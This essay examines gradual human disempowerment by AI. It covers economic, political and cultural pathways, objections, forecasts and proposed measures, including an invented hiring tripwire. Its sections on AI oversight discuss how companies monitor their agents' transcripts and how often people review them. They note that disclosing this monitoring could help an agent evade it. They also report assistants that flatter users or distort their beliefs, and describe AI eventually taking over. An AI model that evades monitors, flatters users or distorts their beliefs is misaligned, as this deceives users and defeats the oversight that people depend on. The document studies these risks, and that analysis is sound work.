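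Workers receive about 60 percent of US output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying. If machines replace their labour and nobody redistributes the proceeds, people will have less to spend, and firms will produce for whoever has the money.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which depend on oil or similar revenue and have less need to tax their citizens or listen to them. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. It could also automate its police and army, whose human members can refuse orders. The comparison only partly supports the argument, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one.

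Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas whether or not those ideas are good for anyone.

Losses in one area can cause losses in another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying for looser rules, which raise their profits further. Remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state as it becomes less reliant on their taxes. Managers and ministers following ordinary incentives are enough to cause all this, even if no AI seeks power.

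People could get richer even as they lose influence. Suppose household spending starts at 70 percent of the economy and grows by 3 percent a year, while the whole economy grows by 10 percent a year because machines increasingly produce for other machines. After 20 years, households spend 1.8 times as much as before, but their share of the economy has fallen to 19 percent. Comparing each year's income with the previous year's would show a gain every time, and the loss of influence would appear only in households' share of the economy.

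*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow path, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society until some shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. The paper calls this an accumulative risk and contrasts it with a decisive risk, which is a sudden large event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't need a final shock. Measuring how well institutions recover from disruptions would help track accumulative risk, but tracking Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would mean measuring who makes the decisions.

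### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that losing wages means losing economic power. He argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and that if AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than half. In the comments, members of Kulveit's team reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will get by, while a pensioner who loses their pension may not. They add that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

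Another commenter answers that such restrictions apply at least as strictly to AI systems, so they would mainly benefit the minority of people who are allowed to invest. That seems right, and it means the worry is that most people lose out to a few people rather than to machines. Davidson also thinks this is the more likely outcome. He guesses that if developers can align AI, meaning make it reliably do what they intend, the disempowerment of everyone is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

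*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers companies run by AI, answers fears of disempowerment by pointing out that people would also keep the vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive but matter less, as politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. A reply to Davidson compares this with Britain, which collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in them. Another commenter objects that English kings lost their power through rebellion, an execution and the overthrow of James II. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but the kings were aware of losing theirs.

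Davidson expects leaders with truthful AI assistants to hear about a coming disaster in time to avoid it. His critics point out that leaders already choose bad advisers. Davidson himself describes how companies might sell AI that flatters its users because users prefer it. An assistant might also be loyal to a ministry or a company instead of the person who runs it.

Competition doesn't obviously force everyone to delegate, either. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, and Davidson thinks they could agree on limits because they deal with one another repeatedly. Kulveit's side answers that the leaders would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and that some might accept a century of wealth and power even if their AI took over afterwards.

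AI companies already face strong pressure to delegate work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. At that rate, a 100-hour job involves 20 hours of work and 80 of waiting. Halving the wait cuts the job to 60 hours, making it 1.7 times as fast. Removing the rest of the wait cuts it to 20 hours, making it three times as fast again. So the fewer people remain in the process, the more a company gains by removing another. But few organisations compete as hard on speed as AI companies, and a court or a water company can wait for a person's approval.

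Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios because their feedback only makes things worse. Societies also argue, organise and fight back, which can slow or reverse a trend. The criticism is fair, but Jedlička doesn't show that opposition would arrive in time. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, assumes instead that institutions will keep attending to visible crises until they lose the ability to deal with slow ones. In this model, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. The model uses no observed data, so those figures depend entirely on its assumptions.

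Waiting to work on a gradual risk is reasonable only if someone is measuring the change and has the power to respond. Davidson's most important objection here is that a gradual risk leaves time to understand it and respond, so most of the work can wait. But soil loss and factory decline were gradual too, and the extra time helped little where people didn't notice the damage or had no reason to act on it.

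There is also no agreed starting point. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on how well institutions serve people today, and that measuring this inaccurately would undermine the rest of the argument. Recording specific facts at a stated date, such as who approves a loan or who can overturn a benefits decision, would be more practical than scoring a whole society.

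### The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with several measures of who is in control. They give no figures for any of these. Partial data exist on corporate decisions and on how closely people supervise AI, but the measures of culture and law still need workable definitions.

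**The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.** In 2024 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that only 2 percent of the AI uses they surveyed in finance were fully autonomous, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026). The share of uses can differ greatly from the share of decisions. If two systems out of 100 each approve a million payments a year without a person, and the other 98 each help with 1,000 decisions, the first two make about 95 percent of the decisions. Most of those payments would be trivial, so a useful count also has to separate routine payments from major decisions such as closing a branch.

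*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a mid-2026 survey of 1,435 German firms, in which 67.3 percent of respondents used AI daily or several times a week. The survey over-represents large firms, and the figure doesn't show whether AI makes any decisions.

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Avelino and colleagues, 2026) divides a company's actions into a trigger, a decision, its execution and an optional check. In a warehouse, for instance, software might detect low stock, choose a supplier and place the order, while a manager checks the invoices each month. A firm could report how often AI handles each stage, which would be more informative than a single figure for "decisions made by AI".

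The fastest recorded change is at Anthropic, where Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. They take this as a sign that important decisions are passing to AI, though they also report that people still set the broad direction and make the major go/no-go decisions. Leading work is different from deciding whether to release a model. Whatever the figure means, it rose so quickly that a survey held every February would have shown almost nothing in 2026 and missed the whole rise until 2027.

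**Unsupervised spending by AI** needs a definition before anyone can count it. If a manager lets an AI agent spend $10,000 a month and never looks at the purchases, a person has approved only the budget. Companies could label each payment that AI starts and record whether a person approved it individually, approved only the spending limit, or checked it afterwards.

AI companies have released some figures on how closely people supervise their agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reports that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of its internal coding sessions were sent for review. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

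A small random sample can reveal a common problem but will usually miss a rare one. If people read 50 random transcripts a week, they would miss a fault that occurs in one transcript per thousand in 95 percent of weeks, because 0.999^50 is about 0.95. Anthropic's staff read flagged transcripts, which works much better than random sampling for faults the monitors detect but doesn't help with faults they miss. A company could look for both kinds of fault by reading some flagged transcripts and some random ones.

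**The share of widely consumed culture made mainly by people** depends on whether researchers count what exists or what people pay attention to. If AI writes 90 of every 100 articles, but readers spend 80 percent of their time on the ten that people wrote, the human share is 10 percent of articles and 80 percent of reading time. The share of attention is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues are worried about. Mixed authorship is harder to classify. A novelist who rejects nine AI drafts and rewrites the tenth has more control over the result than one who publishes the first draft with a few corrections, though both would report their work as "AI-assisted."

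Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. It is a poor guide by itself, because a law's length doesn't show how clear it is, and laws can become more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI. AI might even help drafters simplify them. A more direct test would be to ask citizens and legislators to predict, without using AI, how a law applies to ten imaginary cases, and to repeat this every few years with new laws of the same kind. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly suggests that people have less power over a system if they are less able to predict its behaviour.

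### Why adoption figures are not enough

All these measures can rise while people remain in charge. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if AI writes everyone's code, many people will be pleased that it does so much valuable work. Losing a skill isn't always harmful either. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars can still choose where to go.

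People seem to want this kind of arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 situations in work and everyday life. In their written answers, people tended to accept that AI could do much of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. If they got this, AI use would be very high and disempowerment low, but usage figures would look the same if people approved everything without reading it.

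Researchers have begun to look directly for harmful reliance on AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, substitute Claude's moral judgment for their own or let it make their personal decisions. In a typical case of handing over personal decisions, a user asks Claude for a message to a romantic partner, sends it word for word and returns for the next one.

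Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 percent they had taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it at once. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never tell Claude.

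The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development. Software development accounted for about 40 percent of use, so an average across all conversations mostly reflects subjects where people's own judgment is at little risk.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual harm rose that summer and then fell towards the end of the period. Personal subjects became more common, but risk also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase.

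The observed rise may still come from a change in who gives ratings. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, including 500 complaints about basic errors and 20 conversations with a risk of disempowerment. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the same 20 risky conversations go from 2 percent of the total to 3.3 percent. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The observed rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it is too uncertain to project forward.

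Users rated the risky conversations positively more often than average. This weakens Davidson's hope that people will demand assistants that warn them, at least if companies train their models on users' immediate reactions. Ratings were well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the distortion.

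The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person grows more dependent over months. Claude also classified the conversations. In a check against human judges, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of theirs on a four-level scale, but that counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The numbers are best read as rough magnitudes. Other companies could produce comparable ones because the team published its classifier instructions.

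### Tests of who is in control

**How often people overrule AI.** A falling rate might mean that the advice has improved or that people have stopped checking it:

share overruled = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of good advice rejected

The share of AI recommendations that staff overrule doesn't show on its own whether the AI is working well or staff are missing its errors. A lender's AI might be wrong 10 percent of the time. If staff catch 80 percent of the errors and wrongly reject 1 percent of the good advice, they overrule 8.9 percent of recommendations. That rate falls to 2.6 percent if the AI improves until it is wrong only 2 percent of the time. It also falls to 2.6 percent if the AI stays the same but tired staff catch only 17 percent of its errors.

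*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing reviewers with examples they ought to flag. If a lender plants 100 bad loan recommendations among the real ones each year, and the number its staff catch falls from 80 to 17, their approval has become a formality. A commenter on the proposal warns that testers usually plant the kinds of errors they already expect. Staff may also spot an error but stay silent because they fear legal liability, or report it to managers who respond too slowly. The test should therefore record both whether anyone noticed the error and whether anyone stopped the decision.

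**Whether people could still do the task.** *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal version of this comparison:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what they can expect to achieve after taking the AI's advice

The measure uses the person's original goals to score both what they could have achieved alone and what they achieve with advice. If someone could have reached 70 points alone and reaches 80 with advice, the result is 70 − 80 = −10, which means the advice helped. If they reach only 60, the result is 10, which means it hurt. Because the original goals stay fixed, an adviser can't improve its score by persuading people to want less.

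A person can score well on this index and still be helpless without the AI. An organisation could check for that by having a random sample of staff work without AI for a day and comparing the results with a sample of work from before it adopted the system. The test should focus on the skills people need to judge the AI's work. For example, a doctor who can't recognise a wrong diagnosis can't supervise an AI that makes diagnoses, whereas a loss of typing speed matters little. An organisation that stops hiring beginners might still pass the test for years, until the experienced staff who have these skills retire.

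**Who can reverse the delegation.** *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) ties human influence to people's practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have also lost any realistic way to regain that ability. A city that lets AI allocate its school places is still in control if parents can appeal to a person and the council can return to the old method within a term. But once the council has dismissed the staff, the supplier owns the records and nobody knows the old rules, a vote to change course may have no effect.

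A yearly drill could measure how much the council depends on the AI. The council would run part of the process without the AI and record how long it took, what it cost and who had the authority to order it. A cost that rose every year would show growing dependence, even if every allocation had been fair. Some dependence is worth accepting, since few cities would pay for a second accounting department that used paper ledgers. The drill matters most for decisions that do serious harm when they go wrong.

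### Power concentrated in a few people

AI could also shift power from most people to a few without taking any decisions away from humanity as a whole. Davidson thinks the declining value of ordinary people's labour could leave a small number of capital owners, executives and officials in control. The tests above might not detect this, because those few people could still overrule their AI, do the work themselves and reverse every delegation while everyone else had no say.

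Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share of a market and adding the results. If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the computing power used for AI, the index is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

which is as concentrated as a market with 3.3 equal companies. If the shares become 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent, the index rises to 0.43, equivalent to about 2.4 companies. The result depends on whom the analyst counts. An AI company may rent its computers from a larger firm that can raise the price or end the contract, so the owners and the users of computing power need separate calculations.

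Revenue is a weaker guide, because companies use their most capable models internally before they sell them. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. None of that work appears directly in sales. Two companies could have the same revenue and computing power while one used 20 percent of its computers for its own research and the other used 60 percent. Figures on computing power would show this difference only if they separated internal use from services to customers.

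Early access may be the most important advantage. It can be defined simply as the time between a company's first internal use of a model and the date outsiders can use it. Companies expect that an early lead could become a lasting one once models help build their successors. If the delay grew from two months to eight, the public's picture of what AI could do would become increasingly outdated. An outside auditor could record both dates without revealing how the model works.

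Companies currently publish such information voluntarily, irregularly and by their own measures. Anthropic reports the share of its work led by AI, while OpenAI reports agent workdays, so the figures can't be compared. Either company could also stop publishing or change its definition if the figures became embarrassing. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a common standard for reporting how far companies have delegated work, review and decisions to AI.

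They would let companies report to the government, to the public or to both. Some details need to stay secret, since a full account of how a company monitors its agents might help an agent or an intruder evade the monitoring. But if companies reported only to the government, the information would go only to officials, who may be among those gaining power in Davidson's account. The public could still see summary figures, defined the same way each year, such as the share of decisions a person approved and the number of months between internal use and release.

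## Forecasts and alarm thresholds for AI-driven change

Creeping normality may seem a poor fit for AI, which is changing quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 percent on the standard setup. A change that large is obvious without a control chart. Newspapers also cover every major new model, whereas people outside farming seldom thought much about soil erosion.

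AI capabilities can jump, as the objection says, while their effects on jobs and institutions build up slowly, and most economists seem to expect this. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even moderate progress would mean AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days. Yet the economists expected economic growth, and the share of adults who work or look for work, to stay close to past trends in 2030. Some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

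In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers by 2030. The median economist expected US labour force participation in that scenario to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030. The US rate has not been below 60 percent since the 1960s, but the fall averages only 1.1 percent a year, well below Rejeski's suggested threshold for public attention.

Some effects could build up unseen and then arrive suddenly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. A firm might employ ten more clerks than it needs for five years, then dismiss them all in the first bad quarter. The job figures would show only the dismissals, and people would probably attribute them to the recession.

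Fast change also makes yearly statistics less useful. Suppose the use of AI for some task doubles every six months, and a yearly survey takes nine months to publish. Just before the next results come out, the latest published figure is 21 months old, and use has grown about elevenfold since.

People who follow AI closely can also track the wrong figures. Economists followed American manufacturing closely before 2000, but many relied on output totals that mostly reflected computers. According to EconoTimes, Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work. Staffing records would be needed to show whether this is happening, because AI test scores only help show whether it is possible.

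### What forecasters expect

Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the 25-year study of borders and nuclear weapons, is chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the institute's panel, known as LEAP, which has answered forecasting questions in roughly monthly rounds since 2025. Its 339 experts include AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public answer the same questions.

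In late 2025, LEAP asked what percentage of new hires at the top 15 technology companies would have a year or less of experience. The share was 15 percent in 2019 and 2023 but had since fallen to 7 percent. The median expert expected 7.8 percent in 2040 and the median superforecaster 10 percent, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. If the experts are right, anyone who starts measuring now will see little change by 2040, and would need the 2019 or 2023 figure to see that the share had roughly halved.

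In LEAP's ninth round, in May and June 2026, experts also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian by 2040. The index now classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected little change. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance of at least four, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. As with Hungary, though, a country's classification could change long after its democracy began to decline.

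The most detailed forecasts of AI and work come from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Anyone can forecast on the Metaculus website, and for this project it also employs five professional forecasters, who must explain their reasoning. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. The table shows the Hub's dashboard on 5 December 2026, with the middle half of the combined forecast in brackets. Employment figures are percentage changes from 2025, and the other two rows are levels in percent.

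| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment | 0 (−2.3 to 1.8) | −0.9 (−6.2 to 3.2) | −2.2 (−11.3 to 4.5) |
| Software developers employed | −1.4 (−6.5 to 2.5) | −6.7 (−21.9 to 5.3) | −10.4 (−31.8 to 4.9) |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 7.9 (6.0 to 10.1) | 9.5 (7.1 to 11.7) | 10.5 (7.9 to 13.6) |
| Labour's share of national income | not asked | 57.8 (53.4 to 60.7) | 55.7 (51.0 to 60.3) |

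The median forecast is a loss of about 1 percent of software jobs a year and less than a quarter of a percent of all jobs a year. These changes are slow, but the forecast ranges are wide, and only 42 to 61 people answered each of the questions about total employment. For 2035, the middle half of the forecast runs from the loss of one job in nine to modest growth, and there is an even chance that the outcome falls outside that range.

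Economists are unsure too. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that its panel of economists largely agreed about the near-term job market but disagreed about AI. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* reports similar uncertainty in a May 2026 poll.

It is also hard to tell how much of the Metaculus forecast is due to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3 percent over the next decade, roughly five points more than the Metaculus median. When Metaculus asked forecasters to assume that AI stops improving at roughly its 2026 level, their median for 2035 was a rise of 0.7 percent. So expectations of better AI seem to account for about three of the five points. The rest could come from the spread of existing AI, or from forecasters who think the Bureau is too optimistic, as it was in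 seven consecutive projections. The split is rough because more people answered the main question than the one about AI stagnating.

### How the forecasts have done

The Metaculus questions on jobs start with figures for 2027, so the results so far are mostly about capabilities. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated how well language models would do on three tests. Progress was faster than both groups expected. Experts had given the actual results chances of 21, 25 and 44 percent, and superforecasters had given them 9, 7 and 20 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

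LEAP's forecasters have made the same mistake. In late 2025, the median expert thought the best model would solve 14 percent of the hard problems on a programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, although a commenter pointed out that this meant five of 15 problems. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to handle 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that could handle 3.1-hour tasks.

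Forecasts of job losses are not necessarily too low as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of a white-collar bloodbath, but Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that there was no significant effect on the US labour market so far (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). People may underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly employers will respond. Forecasters should therefore publish both the size and direction of their errors, separately for capabilities and social effects.

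### Questions suited to slow change

A forecasting panel can reveal a slow shift in expectations only if it repeats the same question. In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Forecasters answered on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares only people who answered both times, so changes in who took part can't explain the rise.

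Definitions also have to stay the same. Metaculus will settle its questions about occupations by the 2025 job classifications, converting later figures if the government changes the categories. By contrast, one LEAP question asks what percentage of US work hours a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study will count as assisted by generative AI, but lets a panel choose a similar study instead. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027* reports median expert forecasts of 8 percent for 2027 and 18 percent for 2030. If the replacement study used a broader definition of assisted hours, AI use could appear to grow even if nothing at work had changed.

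Some questions depend on what people will think later. LEAP's panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Panellists who have grown used to capable machines might demand more of them, just as people's idea of normal weather shifts. LEAP reduces this risk by defining the standard as how well human professionals performed in 2025. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The institute had to correct its description of one that asked panellists to predict the panel's own later answers, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

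Forecasters should give levels for five and ten years ahead as well as for next year. In the Metaculus median forecasts, employment in 2027 is the same as in 2025, so a panel that forecast only that far would report no change. Repeating the ten-year question also helps show whether forecasters are updating properly, because new information should move a good forecast up about as often as down. If the forecast for 2035 goes from −2 to −4 to −6 percent in successive years, forecasters are probably reacting too slowly to what they already know.

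It also helps to record early what each scenario predicts for the next few years. Total employment is a poor measure for this because assuming that AI stagnates raises the median Metaculus forecast for 2030 by only 1.8 points, while the middle half of the main forecast spans more than nine. Labour force participation isn't much better. Even under rapid progress, economists' forecasts for 2030 run from 54.7 percent at the 10th percentile to 62.3 percent, almost the same as today's rate, at the 90th, according to Human Resources Director's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Life satisfaction would be worse still. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in LEAP's tenth round, in June and July 2026, most median forecasts for 2040 were only slightly above today's level whether AI progress was slow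 or rapid.

A useful early indicator has clearly different chances under different scenarios. Suppose forecasters agree that entry-level hiring has an 80 percent chance of falling by a tenth within two years if progress is rapid, and a 20 percent chance otherwise. The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. If hiring did fall by a tenth, that chance should rise to

0.14 × 0.8 ÷ (0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.2) = 0.39

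or 39 percent. If hiring did not fall that far, it should drop to 4 percent. Agreeing on the 80 and the 20 beforehand makes it harder for either side to explain the result away.

### A tripwire for entry-level hiring

A tripwire is a measurable threshold, set in advance, that triggers a stated response when it is crossed. This example uses monthly hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, because hiring changes long before total employment does. The country and all its numbers are invented.

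Between 2015 and 2019, employers there hired 80 people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations for every 100 they hired into unexposed ones. The statistics office uses this ratio as a fixed baseline, set to 100. Every month it adjusts the new ratio for seasonal patterns and calculates it as a percentage of the baseline. In the baseline years, this index had a standard deviation of 5 points.

The unexposed occupations are the comparison group. If a recession cuts all hiring by a quarter, exposed hiring falls from 80 to 60 and unexposed hiring from 100 to 75, so the index stays at 100. If employers also use the recession to replace beginners with AI, exposed hiring might fall to 51, and the index would fall to 85. The index can overstate the fall in exposed hiring, because graduates who can't get exposed jobs may take unexposed ones. If exposed hiring fell from 80 to 70 and unexposed hiring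 rose from 100 to 105, the index would fall by 17 percent, although exposed hiring had fallen by only 12.5 percent. The office therefore publishes both counts alongside the index.

The office uses a cusum to decide when a fall is more than noise. Each month it subtracts the index from 97.5 and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it would go negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes 25. If the noise is independent from month to month, false alarms occur about once every 930 months, or 77 years. That is half as often as with the two-sided chart described earlier, because this one detects only falls. If 50 regions each ran their own chart, there would be a false alarm somewhere about every 19 months.

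Suppose the index starts to slip by a quarter of a point a month. Ignoring noise, the alarm comes after two years, with the index at 94. If the office instead reset its target every January to the previous year's average, the alarm would come after five years, with the index at 85. A sudden fall of 20 points would set off the alarm in the second month.

The noise in real hiring figures is correlated from one month to the next, so false alarms would be more common than this. If that correlation is 0.5, the office can roughly restore the false-alarm rate by raising both the allowance and the limit by 73 percent. It would then take about three years to detect the slow decline.

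The head of the statistics office announces the total with each monthly release, and no minister can delay it. An alarm shows that the ratio has changed, but not why. Within 30 days the office checks for errors, such as a change in the set of firms supplying data, and looks at hiring of older workers in the same occupations. Within 90 days an independent panel publishes its view of the cause. If the panel thinks AI is a likely cause, the labour minister must start a training and hiring programme that parliament has already funded, or explain in writing why not. The programme ends once the index has stayed above 95 for a year.

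Agreeing on a response and its funding in advance may matter more than the statistics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 72 percent of economists supported retraining for people who leave jobs at high risk of automation. They expected it to raise labour force participation by one percentage point in 2030 if AI progress was rapid, but they saw only a 10 percent chance that the government would introduce it. In July 2026, more than 200 economists made a similar point in a statement: "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation" (quoted in Wilson 2026, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*).

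An American version of the alarm with a pre-ChatGPT baseline would probably go off immediately, because the position of young workers in exposed occupations has already worsened so much. A 2026 baseline would avoid the alarm by treating that decline as normal. It would be better to investigate the first alarm now and set further thresholds for larger declines.

### How tripwires fail

People who set a threshold often change their minds when they reach it. NASA, for example, kept waiving its launch constraint over the space shuttle's damaged O-rings. Some revisions are justified, because a threshold may turn out to be badly chosen. One safeguard is to let revisions take effect only after a year, and to keep publishing results under both the old rule and the new one.

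A narrow definition can also exclude the kind of event people were worried about. LEAP asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50 percent chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecast needs strict wording so that somebody can score it, but the person in charge of a tripwire should also have to report near misses.

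Once money or reputation depends on an indicator, people have a reason to manipulate it. An employer could retitle a junior analyst as a client assistant, which might move the job out of the group counted as exposed to AI. If an alarm brings hiring subsidies, employers might postpone hiring until it sounds. Tax and payroll records are harder to manipulate than a special survey, and a national index is hard for any single firm to move. Firms can also distort the figures unintentionally, as when American factories took on temporary workers whom statisticians counted in the service sector.

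It may also be unclear who should respond to an alarm. If the statistics office, the labour ministry and the central bank all receive the same warning, each can reasonably wait for the others. Giving a named official a deadline to respond solves part of the problem. A response that starts automatically unless that official stops it is safer still, because it goes ahead even if the official does nothing.

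### Reporting rules on AI and jobs

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who give notice of large layoffs whether automation is a cause, and if so, which technology. These notices help track sudden cuts but, like benefit claims, miss jobs that employers never offer.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also have to report how many positions they had left unfilled because of AI, which is the figure most relevant to a slow decline in employment.

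Both rules rely on employers to decide what AI caused. Suppose four people leave a team, and the manager doesn't replace them because sales are weak and the remaining staff now use AI. The manager could honestly report four AI-related losses or none. A company that fears bad publicity will prefer to report none, while one that wants to impress investors may prefer four. One of the Metaculus forecasters doubts that AI was the immediate cause of most of the job losses attributed to it so far.

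Asking employers for facts and leaving the question of cause to analysts would be more reliable. American employers already report each worker's pay to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. If states collected occupations and matched the records with workers' ages, they could count the young people hired into AI-exposed occupations at nearly every firm, including the small and new ones that private payroll data can miss.
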